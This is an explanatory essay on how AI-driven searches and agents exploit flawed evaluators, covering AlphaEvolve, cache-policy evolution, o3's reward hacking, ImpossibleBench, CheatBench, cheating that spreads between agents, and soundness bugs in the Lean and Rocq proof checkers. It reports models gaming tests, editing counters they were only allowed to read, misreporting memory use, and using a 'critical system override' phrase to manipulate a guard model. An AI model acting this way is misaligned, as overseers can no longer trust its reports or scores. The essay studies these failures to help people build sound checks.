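When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, it exploited evaluator errors often enough that they named this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause they list is an evaluator that checks a condition such as positivity only at separate points. Another appeared in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had already proved that the answer, in the problem's units, lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates an area from the function's values at selected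 points. AlphaEvolve could propose any formula, and it always ended up with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was wrong and the score was impossibly high.

The researchers write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. These worked well on related problems and can be checked exactly. Each integral becomes a finite sum, and the overlap changes linearly between shifts that are whole multiples of the step width. If a whole number of steps fits between 0 and 1, the smallest overlap therefore occurs at one of those shifts, and the evaluator can check them all.

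### Three exploits in the moving sofa problem

The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. In one three-dimensional version, the goal is to find the body of largest volume that can move through a corridor with a square cross-section and two turns, first sideways and then upwards. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) improved on AlphaEvolve's answer and documented three ways to inflate the score. Tang's optimisers were purely numerical and used no language model.

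A candidate here is a path, given as a list of positions and orientations. The evaluator divides a block of material into small cells, moves the block along the path, and deletes every cell that leaves the corridor at any listed position. The score is the volume that remains. Because a cell could leave the corridor between two listed positions, the evaluator first splits every step longer than a set limit into shorter ones.

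The first exploit arose because Tang's program, to save time, worked out how to divide the steps only once, from the starting path, and reused that pattern. During the search, the listed positions moved about 30% further apart, so the program checked too few positions and kept cells it should have removed. The reported volume was 1.890, but it fell to 1.841 when Tang divided the steps again for the final path. In later runs, the program recalculated the pattern at least every 25 iterations, which reduced the discrepancy to less than 0.0001.

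The second weakness was in the obvious remedy, a penalty for spreading the positions out. The optimiser follows slopes, so it needs a penalty that changes smoothly. The number of positions after division changes in jumps, because a step that grows from 95% to 105% of the limit needs an extra position. In a well-optimised path, most steps were just below the limit. Stretching such a path by 10% raised the true number of positions by 47%, but a simple smooth approximation rose by only 4%, below the 5% that would trigger the alarm. Tang replaced the approximation with a steeper function that follows the jumps, and used the exact count to judge the result.

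The third exploit was a product of the grid. A search with cells 0.01 wide raised the volume by 0.0040, but only 0.0005 of this remained with cells half as wide. Rescoring the finished paths on a finer grid would not have solved the problem, because the coarse grid had already guided the search in the wrong direction. Tang therefore ran the final search with the smaller cells and checked its result with smaller ones still:

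| Cell width | Starting path | Final path | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8926 | 1.8828 | −0.0098 |
| 0.005 (used in the search) | 1.8813 | 1.8898 | +0.0085 |
| 0.0025 (used as a check) | 1.8824 | 1.8879 | +0.0055 |

The starting path came from an earlier search on the coarsest grid, and that search had inflated the path's score on that grid. The better path scores worse than the starting path there, so an evaluator using that grid would have rejected the improvement. The check also shows that about a third of the gain at 0.005 was still an artefact of the grid.

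### Checking the result again, exactly

An approximate evaluator can still guide a search if a strict one checks the results. The strict check can be slow because it only needs to run on a few candidates.

AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions needed a check for rounding error. Georgiev and colleagues gave the spheres radius 1 and placed the centres of the outer ones at distance 2 from the origin. Two spheres overlap if the distance d between their centres is less than 2, so each overlapping pair added a penalty of 2 − d. A total of exactly zero would mean a valid arrangement, but rounding often leaves a tiny positive number. The researchers report that when the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could prove that the arrangement could be turned into an exact one.

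One way to get an exact result is to enlarge the arrangement and round every coordinate to a whole number. The user then checks that no two points are closer together than the largest distance of any point from the origin. Take two of these points, x and y, with y at least as far from the origin as x. The check ensures that |x − y| ≥ |y|, so the angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (|x|² + |y|² − |x − y|²) / (2|x||y|) ≤ |x| / (2|y|) ≤ 1/2.

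The angle is therefore at least 60°, so spheres of radius 1 centered at distance 2 in those two directions do not overlap. All the squared distances are whole numbers, so a computer can compare them without rounding, and 593 spheres have only 175,528 pairs to check. The method needs a little slack between the spheres. If the rounded points fail the check, a tiny penalty alone does not prove that the spheres can fit without overlapping.

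Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, had a much larger calculation to check. They lowered the upper bound on the exponent for large matrices from 2.371339 to 2.371177, a record that OpenAI's 9/4 has since beaten. The improvement is less than 0.0002, and it depends on nearly 7 million numbers that a program had adjusted using ordinary rounded arithmetic. By an earlier theorem, any numbers that satisfy certain conditions prove a bound. In this case the main condition is

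E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where Ω is the claimed bound and E and M are calculated from the adjusted numbers.

For the final check, the researchers rounded the numbers to fractions and then used exact arithmetic. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so the program replaced each one with a fraction slightly above or below it, whichever made the condition harder to meet. For example, the right-hand side is 22.458839…, and 22.45884 would be a safe replacement. A few quantities have no exact formula, so the researchers proved a limit on the error for these and assumed the worst case. These approximations can therefore weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

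Tang's final volumes also come from a stricter program, which Georgiev and colleagues had published with their own result. It splits the motion into rotations and straight moves along one axis at a time. For a straight move, it checks only the two ends of each point's path, which is enough because any line parallel to an axis crosses this corridor in one unbroken stretch. For a rotation, it encloses the point's path in a box and checks the eight corners. Tang proves that if all the corners of a box are inside this corridor, the whole box is. These finite checks therefore cover the whole motion of each point, unlike the check on the sine function.

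With the same settings, the program certifies 1.8355 for Tang's path and 1.8179 for AlphaEvolve's, and with a finer grid it certifies 1.8558 for Tang's. The program counts a small cube as safe if 64 points in and around it are safe, but this step still lacks a proof, because part of a rotated cube might stick out between those points. The missing proof affects both results, so it does not explain Tang's improvement.

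### Caches, schedulers and other systems code

There is rarely a theorem that allows an exact check of programs that manage computers, so the evaluator is usually a simulator or a benchmark. Its flaws tend to be missing checks.

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, which takes up a lot of memory for long prompts. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for programs that decide which tokens to drop. Two of four runs in one experiment produced programs that supposedly discarded 88% of the cache but actually kept every token. These programs scored 95.6 on a reading benchmark, compared with 95.7 for the full cache. The researchers discovered the problem by checking which tokens the programs kept.

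The cause was the deletion of five characters. The original program sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last, then used "[-k:]" to return only those k. The language model had dropped "[-k:]", so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator did not check its length. With the characters restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best existing method in the comparison scored 70.6.

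The same edit ruined a later, longer run. After 1,073 rounds, the best program was a valid one that scored 90.7 while discarding 83% of the cache. By round 1,264, a program that lacked the five characters and scored 95.6 had replaced it, and the search did not keep the valid program. This time the missing characters were in code that the model was not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the boundary, but the standard prompt did not mention it and the search software did not enforce it. The evaluator now checks the number of tokens at every stage and treats a violation as invalid output, so such a program gets no score.

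In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) report an exploit in a different kind of cache, one that holds frequently used data. They first ran an ordinary evolutionary search in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that decide what to remove when the cache is full. Each program has to declare how much memory it uses for its own records. Several, including the best one, declared 16 bytes per item but used up to 40. The simulator used the declared figure to decide whether another item would fit, so the cache held more than its real capacity and more often contained the requested data. With a million items, 24 undeclared bytes each would come to 24 megabytes.

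The researchers then gave the job to a coding agent that could explore the simulator's code. Four of its ten programs changed internal counters that they were only allowed to read. Another bug, in which a program freed the same memory twice, never showed up in testing. In response, the team built Vulcan, which lets the language model write only the decision rule, in a restricted language, and leaves memory and record-keeping to trusted code.

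Oved and colleagues measured how much such exploits distort comparisons between search methods. They tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination, and compared the best result with the best of many independent samples that cost the same amount of computing. They then checked whether the winning programs had done the task. Three of the five evaluators had accepted programs that skipped most of it, and one of these also accepted programs that misreported their costs:

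| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on evolution's best score relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Sending data between computers | no data delivered | 2 of 113 | almost none |
| Sending data between computers | a false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 | fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
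| Serving language models | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | none, as a separate check removed them |
| Packing circles in a square | nothing wrong | 0 of 120 | none |
| Placing points in a triangle | nothing wrong | 0 of 120 | none |

Only three of 120 scheduling runs ended with an exploit, but one of them made evolution look five times as good as sampling. At that rate, 1 in 40, the best of 40 runs has a 64% chance of being an exploit. The two geometry evaluators let no exploits through because they check the final arrangement themselves.

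With the exploits removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations. Both the size of this advantage and the exploits depend on the generator. When the researchers repeated the scheduling task with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes code for Nvidia's graphics chips, and reported that the code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard versions. Outside programmers tested the code and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana AI then corrected its announcement, acknowledging that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

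### Evaluators that contain a language model

Adding the missing checks to these systems took a few lines of code. An evaluator that relies on a trained model, such as a language model, is harder to fix because nobody can list all the inputs that mislead it.

Georgiev and colleagues saw a search exploit its evaluator when they let AlphaEvolve write programs that could question a language model. In one game, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to see the function's value at a point, or pay more to ask a simple question of a language model that knew the function. Each evaluation needed hundreds of these questions, so the researchers used a very cheap model. They had told it never to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula when a question was worded the right way. Soon the best programs were the ones that extracted the formula fastest.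 The researchers stopped this by limiting the replies to "yes" and "no", though the model still often gave wrong answers.

In a second game, the evaluator's mistakes gave a correct solution a low score. A program could put two yes-or-no questions to three guards before opening one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third did either depending on the question. AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the cheap language models playing the guards made mistakes on questions about how they would answer another question. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions stopped following the puzzle's logic and told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to answer truthfully, which earned the full $110. The model's notes described this approach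 as an attack on the simulation, so the exploit was not purely an accident of selection.

Dharna and colleagues report a case in which comments in generated code misled the model judging it. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labeled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to cover every combination of skills. In one experiment, the first model began to add comments saying that simple puzzles needed advanced skills. The second model copied these claims into its labels, which made the collection look far more varied than it was. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments from the code shown to the second model.

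Hiding the comments worked because they were not needed for the judgment. The same fix was not possible in Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 system, because the text that misled its judge was the text being assessed. Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a chat model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find the model's weaknesses. The first version scored each prompt by a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search produced strange prompts, unlike anything in the training data of either model. Some made the chat model give unsafe answers, as intended, but others led the classifier to rate safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that they replaced the score with a judge that compares answers. This judge was harder to mislead,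 but it is also a trained model, so a longer search might find prompts that mislead it too.

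## Does the guarantee survive a generator that aims at the score?

Most of the exploits described so far began as accidents that a search then kept. A generator can also aim at the score. Training may have rewarded it for passing similar evaluators, or it may work out from the task how the evaluator will score its answer and write something that passes.

A sound evaluator that candidates cannot alter gives the same guarantee in either case. A model trained for years to do well on the cap set evaluator could still return only cap sets, and the training would help by raising p, the share of its answers that are right. (Lean fell short of this standard when some theorem provers trained against it learned to use a bug.)

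With an imperfect evaluator, the difference matters because f, the share of wrong answers that pass, depends on which wrong answers the generator gives. If an evaluator accepts 1 in 10,000 of one generator's wrong answers, and 1% of that generator's answers are right (p = 0.01), then 99% of accepted answers are right. Suppose a second generator has the same p, but a tenth of its wrong answers are exploits that always pass. With the same evaluator, f is now about 10%, and only 9% of accepted answers are right.

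### Models that exploit their tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes exploits by OpenAI's o3 on software development and AI research tasks. METR found them in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST tasks and about 30% of runs on the RE-Bench tasks. On one RE-Bench task, every run contained an attempt. In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison does not show why the rates differed.

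In one task, o3 was asked to speed up a calculation. Its program looked up the answer that the scoring software had already computed, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

It can be hard to tell whether a model that breaks a rule is aiming at the score or making a mistake. In one task, models often used operations the instructions had forbidden, and the scorer missed many of the violations. METR left the task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule.

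In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided part of this difficulty by changing the tests for programming problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the problem descriptions. For example, a test might require a program to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers instructed the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. No program that follows the description can pass such tests, so the share of runs that pass is f. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks altered in the same way.

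With the same model and tests, f also changed with the wording of the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and report any faulty test. For o3, the stricter prompt lowered the rate from over 85% to 33%.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that a model may treat a contradictory test as a mistake, work around it and openly say so. This is a fair reason not to call every pass dishonest, but a search that selects programs only by their test results would still keep the resulting program.

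### How much do models differ?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often AI agents exploit their tasks in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

CheatBench covers ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games. In most of them, Phan and colleagues plant a clue that leads to forbidden help, such as another applicant's answer in a writing test. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to use the help does, even if the attempt fails. Three models appear in both sets of results:

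| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other models in both tests, but neither test gives a rate that a user could put into the formula for another evaluator. The rate also depends on the software that runs the model. When Phan and colleagues moved Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's own agent software to a general-purpose version, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

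Even the lowest rate is high for a long search. If each candidate had a 0.8% chance of being an exploit, a search of 100 candidates would have a 55% chance of producing at least one. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as aiming for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day.

### Are stronger models more or less reliable?

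In the Princeton experiment on resampling, programs that passed the tests were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, seem to have found the opposite. They had two OpenAI models search for ways to pack 26 circles into a square, with the sum of the radii as the score. On average, 7.8% of the stronger model's candidates exploited the scorer in one setting and 16.6% in another. The smaller model produced no exploits in either. Without a filter for exploits, the stronger model's searches produced scores above 10 billion, while the best valid score was about 2.636. Each setting had only two runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

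As with the HumanEval figures, a higher f need not make a stronger model's accepted answers less reliable, but on hard tasks it can. Suppose a weak model passes only by accident, with f = 2%, while a strong one also finds an exploit for half of the tasks it fails, so that f = 51%. For 1,000 answers, these invented figures give:

| Task and model | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share right |
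|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, weak model (p = 0.1) | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| Easy task, strong model (p = 0.9) | 900 | 51 | 95% |
| Hard task, weak model (p = 0.001) | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Hard task, strong model (p = 0.01) | 10 | 505 | 2% |

On the hard task, the strong model's accepted answers are less reliable than the weak model's, even though the strong model is ten times as likely to produce a correct answer. This is the case to worry about, because people tend to use long searches for hard problems.

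Capability cannot explain all of the variation in how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs, where an honest solution was available. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of cases, while Thaman found none by Claude Opus 4.5. In ImpossibleBench, too, the newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

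Capability does affect what a model can find. Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with three later models on the same tasks. The two earlier models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. Lower capability could explain why they found fewer clues, but the smaller share they acted on suggests that the later models were also more willing to cheat.

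### What does training against an imperfect evaluator do?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an evaluator scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the evaluator accepts an exploit, training reinforces it just as it would a right answer.

In a simple model of this process, training on a task multiplies the odds of every accepted answer, relative to the rejected ones, by 10,000. Exploits start at 0.01% of answers on both an easy and a hard task:

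| | Right answers | Exploits | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, before training | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| Easy task, after training | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Hard task, before training | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Hard task, after training | 0.5% | 49.8% | 49.8% |

The model mainly learns to do the work on the easy task, but it mainly learns the exploit on the hard one because there were almost no right answers to reward. The share of accepted answers that are right stays at 99% on the easy task and 1% on the hard task, while f rises to about 50% on both. In real training, what a model learns on one task can also affect how it does another, so an exploit learned on hard tasks may turn up on easy ones.

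The best evidence comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a design and initial training. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four types of task. R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks, 81.2% against 77.8%. The two models' later training differed in more than one way, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

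Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them. The researchers also could not tell how much came from training having rewarded exploits and how much from the reasoning style it taught.

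The scorer in training is often another model, which can reward odd features of an answer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on its scores learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of these models' answers to train further models, which learned to do the same. Phan and colleagues mention a training run, which Anthropic undid, in which agents learned to fill their answers with disclaimers because a score for honesty rewarded this.

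### Does the habit carry over to other tasks?

The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared had been trained largely on mathematics and programming. After reinforcement learning, exploits rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, such as customer service and sales. METR found that on one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read a set of answers that did not exist, possibly because of its training.

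Training on examples of exploits can have a similar effect. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model on exploits that did little harm, and the model then also used exploits that required serious harm and evading oversight. Thaman cites a study from Anthropic in which a model that had learned exploits on real coding tasks also became deceptive in some unrelated tests. These findings concern the models' general behaviour, so a generator may already tend to exploit tests before a search with an evaluator begins, even if that search never rewards exploits.

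### One accepted exploit leads to others

A model can also pick up an exploit from its prompt, with no further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Most used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, and each had one faulty test. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to stop if they could not do the task properly.

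Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's exploit labelled "accepted" broke it too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even with nothing in the record, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

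Rejecting exploits did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take the label as permission and learn the method from the code. The result fits this explanation, since agents can still learn the method from a rejected exploit.

Cheating carried over to a second problem mainly when the same conversation continued. In that case, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

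Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. After three further rounds, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

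Vaid planted the first exploit in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, in which every program without an exploit fails, so the rates in ordinary work could be much lower. But an evolutionary search creates similar conditions by design, because it puts high-scoring earlier programs into each new prompt. An exploit in its database can therefore spread when the generator imitates it in a new program, as well as when the generator modifies a program that already contains it.

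### Can instructions and training prevent it?

Both can lower the rate, sometimes a great deal, but results for instructions vary widely. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench nearly stopped GPT-5 from cheating on one set of tasks. In METR's tests, o3 used exploits in 80% of runs on one task, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, according to figures MIRI reproduces. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference doesn't show that the request increased cheating, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

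Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid. Every model then used the exploit less often, except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. A user who knew the exploit in advance could usually fix the evaluator instead, so general instructions are a more realistic test. Phan and colleagues added short reminders such as "Don't cheat!", which often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

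Letting a model stop and ask for human help can work better. When Zhong and colleagues added this option to the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Training may explain why some recent models do well. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's accepted exploit in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another. In CheatBench's mathematical research tasks, the same model tried to use a forbidden proof in 62% of runs.

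The exploit rate also depends on task difficulty. When Thaman made the tasks harder to solve honestly but left the available exploits unchanged, the rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the second increase is too small to be conclusive on its own. A user who measures f on easy tasks is therefore likely to underestimate it for hard ones.

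Training against exploits also depends on detecting them, often with a second model that monitors the first. METR warns that penalising a model whenever the monitor detects an exploit also encourages exploits that the monitor misses. The monitor is an imperfect evaluator too, so detected exploits could fall either because the model produces fewer or because the monitor misses more of them.

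## How far can a proof checker be trusted?

A generator that optimizes for the score does no harm if the evaluator is sound and the generator cannot tamper with it. Proof checkers come closest to this standard, and mathematicians wanted them long before language models could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, a panel of twelve referees was 99% sure after four years that the proof was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check every step. He estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that this took about 20 years of human work. By September 2026, Anthropic's AI had written a 13-million-line machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last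 Theorem in 11 days. No panel of referees could read that much, so confidence in such a proof depends on the checker.

### A small program that checks every step

Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, has two main parts. The larger part lets a person or a language model write a proof in shorthand, with commands called tactics that fill in routine steps, and translates the proof into one long expression in a minimal logical language. The smaller part, the kernel, checks that expression.

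In this language a statement is a type, much as "whole number" is a type in ordinary programming, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose that h is a theorem saying that every number divisible by 4 is even, and that k is a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. Then the expression

h 12 k

is a proof that 12 is even. To check it, the kernel looks up what h requires, which is a number and a proof that 4 divides that number. It confirms that 12 is a number and that k proves this fact about 12. If k were about 16 instead, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the expression. A longer proof involves many more comparisons of this kind.

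If a tactic has a bug or a language model generates an invalid step, the resulting expression has the wrong type and the checker rejects it. Users therefore don't have to trust the tools that produced the proof, just as users of a certifying program don't have to trust the part that finds the answer.

### What remains in the trusted base

They do have to trust several other things:

- The kernel, which is software and can have bugs.
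- The logic and its axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory, with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in this set theory.
- The surrounding program, which reads the proof, passes it to the kernel and reports the result.
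- The machine, including the operating system, the processor and the compiler that built Lean.

Even if all of these work, the formal statement may not say what its author meant, which is a separate problem.

The axioms are the easiest part to check. Lean lets users add their own, so a worthless proof could assume its conclusion as an axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof of any statement. Mathematicians use it to outline a proof first and fill in the gaps later. Lean accepts a file with such a gap but shows a warning and records the gap as an axiom.

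An axiom audit lists every axiom behind a theorem, including those behind the earlier theorems it uses, so it reveals a gap even if nobody saw the warning. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets users treat related objects as equal, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4. The third is the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty collection.

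The surrounding program is harder to check. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and a proof file can run code while Lean compiles it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project could spoil the verification or destroy files. Such code could also falsify the results of an axiom audit that runs in the same process.

Comparator is a tool for this situation from the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to judge AI systems' proofs in a benchmark of open problems. The user supplies a trusted statement, and the AI system supplies a file that supposedly proves it. Comparator then does four things:

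1. It compiles both files in a sandbox, which restricts what any code in them can change.
2. It confirms that the submitted theorem, and every definition the theorem depends on, is identical to the trusted version.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.
4. It replays the whole proof through the kernel from scratch, because a file can avoid the kernel during compilation.

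Adamczewski and Bloom also keep the AI system in a separate container. Only the text of its proof leaves the container, so the system gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean. Users then have to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

### Failures outside the kernel

Some AI provers learned to use a bug in "apply?", a Lean tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current step. If it finds none, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with the placeholder "sorry". In an older version of Lean, the usual warning about "sorry" sometimes failed to appear. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model that DeepSeek released in 2025, wrote proofs that relied on this. The scoring software checked for the warning, so it counted these proofs as complete, but an axiom audit would have exposed them.

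In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The proof relied on a flaw in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The company found the flaw while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to review code. It stresses that the kernel was not at fault, so a replay in a separate process, like Comparator's, should reject the proof.

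Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for programs written in Lean, has had bugs too. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes an experiment in which Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on a compression library written in Lean. In about 106 million runs, it found a bug in the runtime that let a program run past the end of a block of memory. Some proof checkers are Lean programs that depend on the same runtime, though nobody used this bug to fake a proof.

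### Failures in the kernel

A kernel bug can be far worse than one wrong theorem, because any statement can be proved from a single contradiction. Suppose a bug lets someone prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number x gives 0 = x, so all numbers are equal and every equation is true. Logicians use the name False for a statement that has no valid proof. Anyone who gets a checker to accept a proof of False can then "prove" any conjecture.

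In March 2026, a bug hunt with Claude found seven proofs of False in Rocq, a widely used proof checker formerly called Coq. In July, Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean that let malicious code make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July point out that the code had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already fake a result in simpler ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

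Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry". The bug behind it was that Lean's kernel did not check one kind of unused input in certain recursive definitions, and according to Lean's release note (2026) of 28 July, it worked even against Comparator.

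Many users also run a second checker, such as nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did not have this bug, but an unrelated bug in it had been fixed only shortly before. Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both bugs and so pass both the official kernel and an outdated copy of nanoda. Apparently, the official kernel never checked the invalid part of the proof, while the old nanoda checked it but wrongly accepted it. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof.

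According to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as quoted in skybrian-links, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. By then, the false proof had been public for three days.

More fixes followed. The Lean (2026) release notes for 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected Comparator users who did not also run another checker. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore claim slightly too much when they call an accepted proof definitive.

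### Are several checkers enough?

Supporters of Lean can reply that these discoveries make it safer, because each published bug leads to a fix and a new test. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers, now includes a test based on the Collatz disproof. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reports that 15 of 19 programs reject it. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads proofs without checking them. The remaining two crashed or declined to give a verdict. According to Lean's presentation slides (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone.

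If faults are accidental, acceptance by two independent checkers is strong evidence that a proof is correct, because a faulty proof that passes one by chance will rarely pass the other. It is weaker evidence if the generator has found a way to exploit both checkers, because every proof that does so will pass. A third checker helps only if the same proof can't be made to exploit it too.

Counting checkers can also make them seem more independent than they are, as it did with panels of language models. The arena now has 36 checkers, but judging by names such as "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda", some seem to share code or a design, and so may share bugs.

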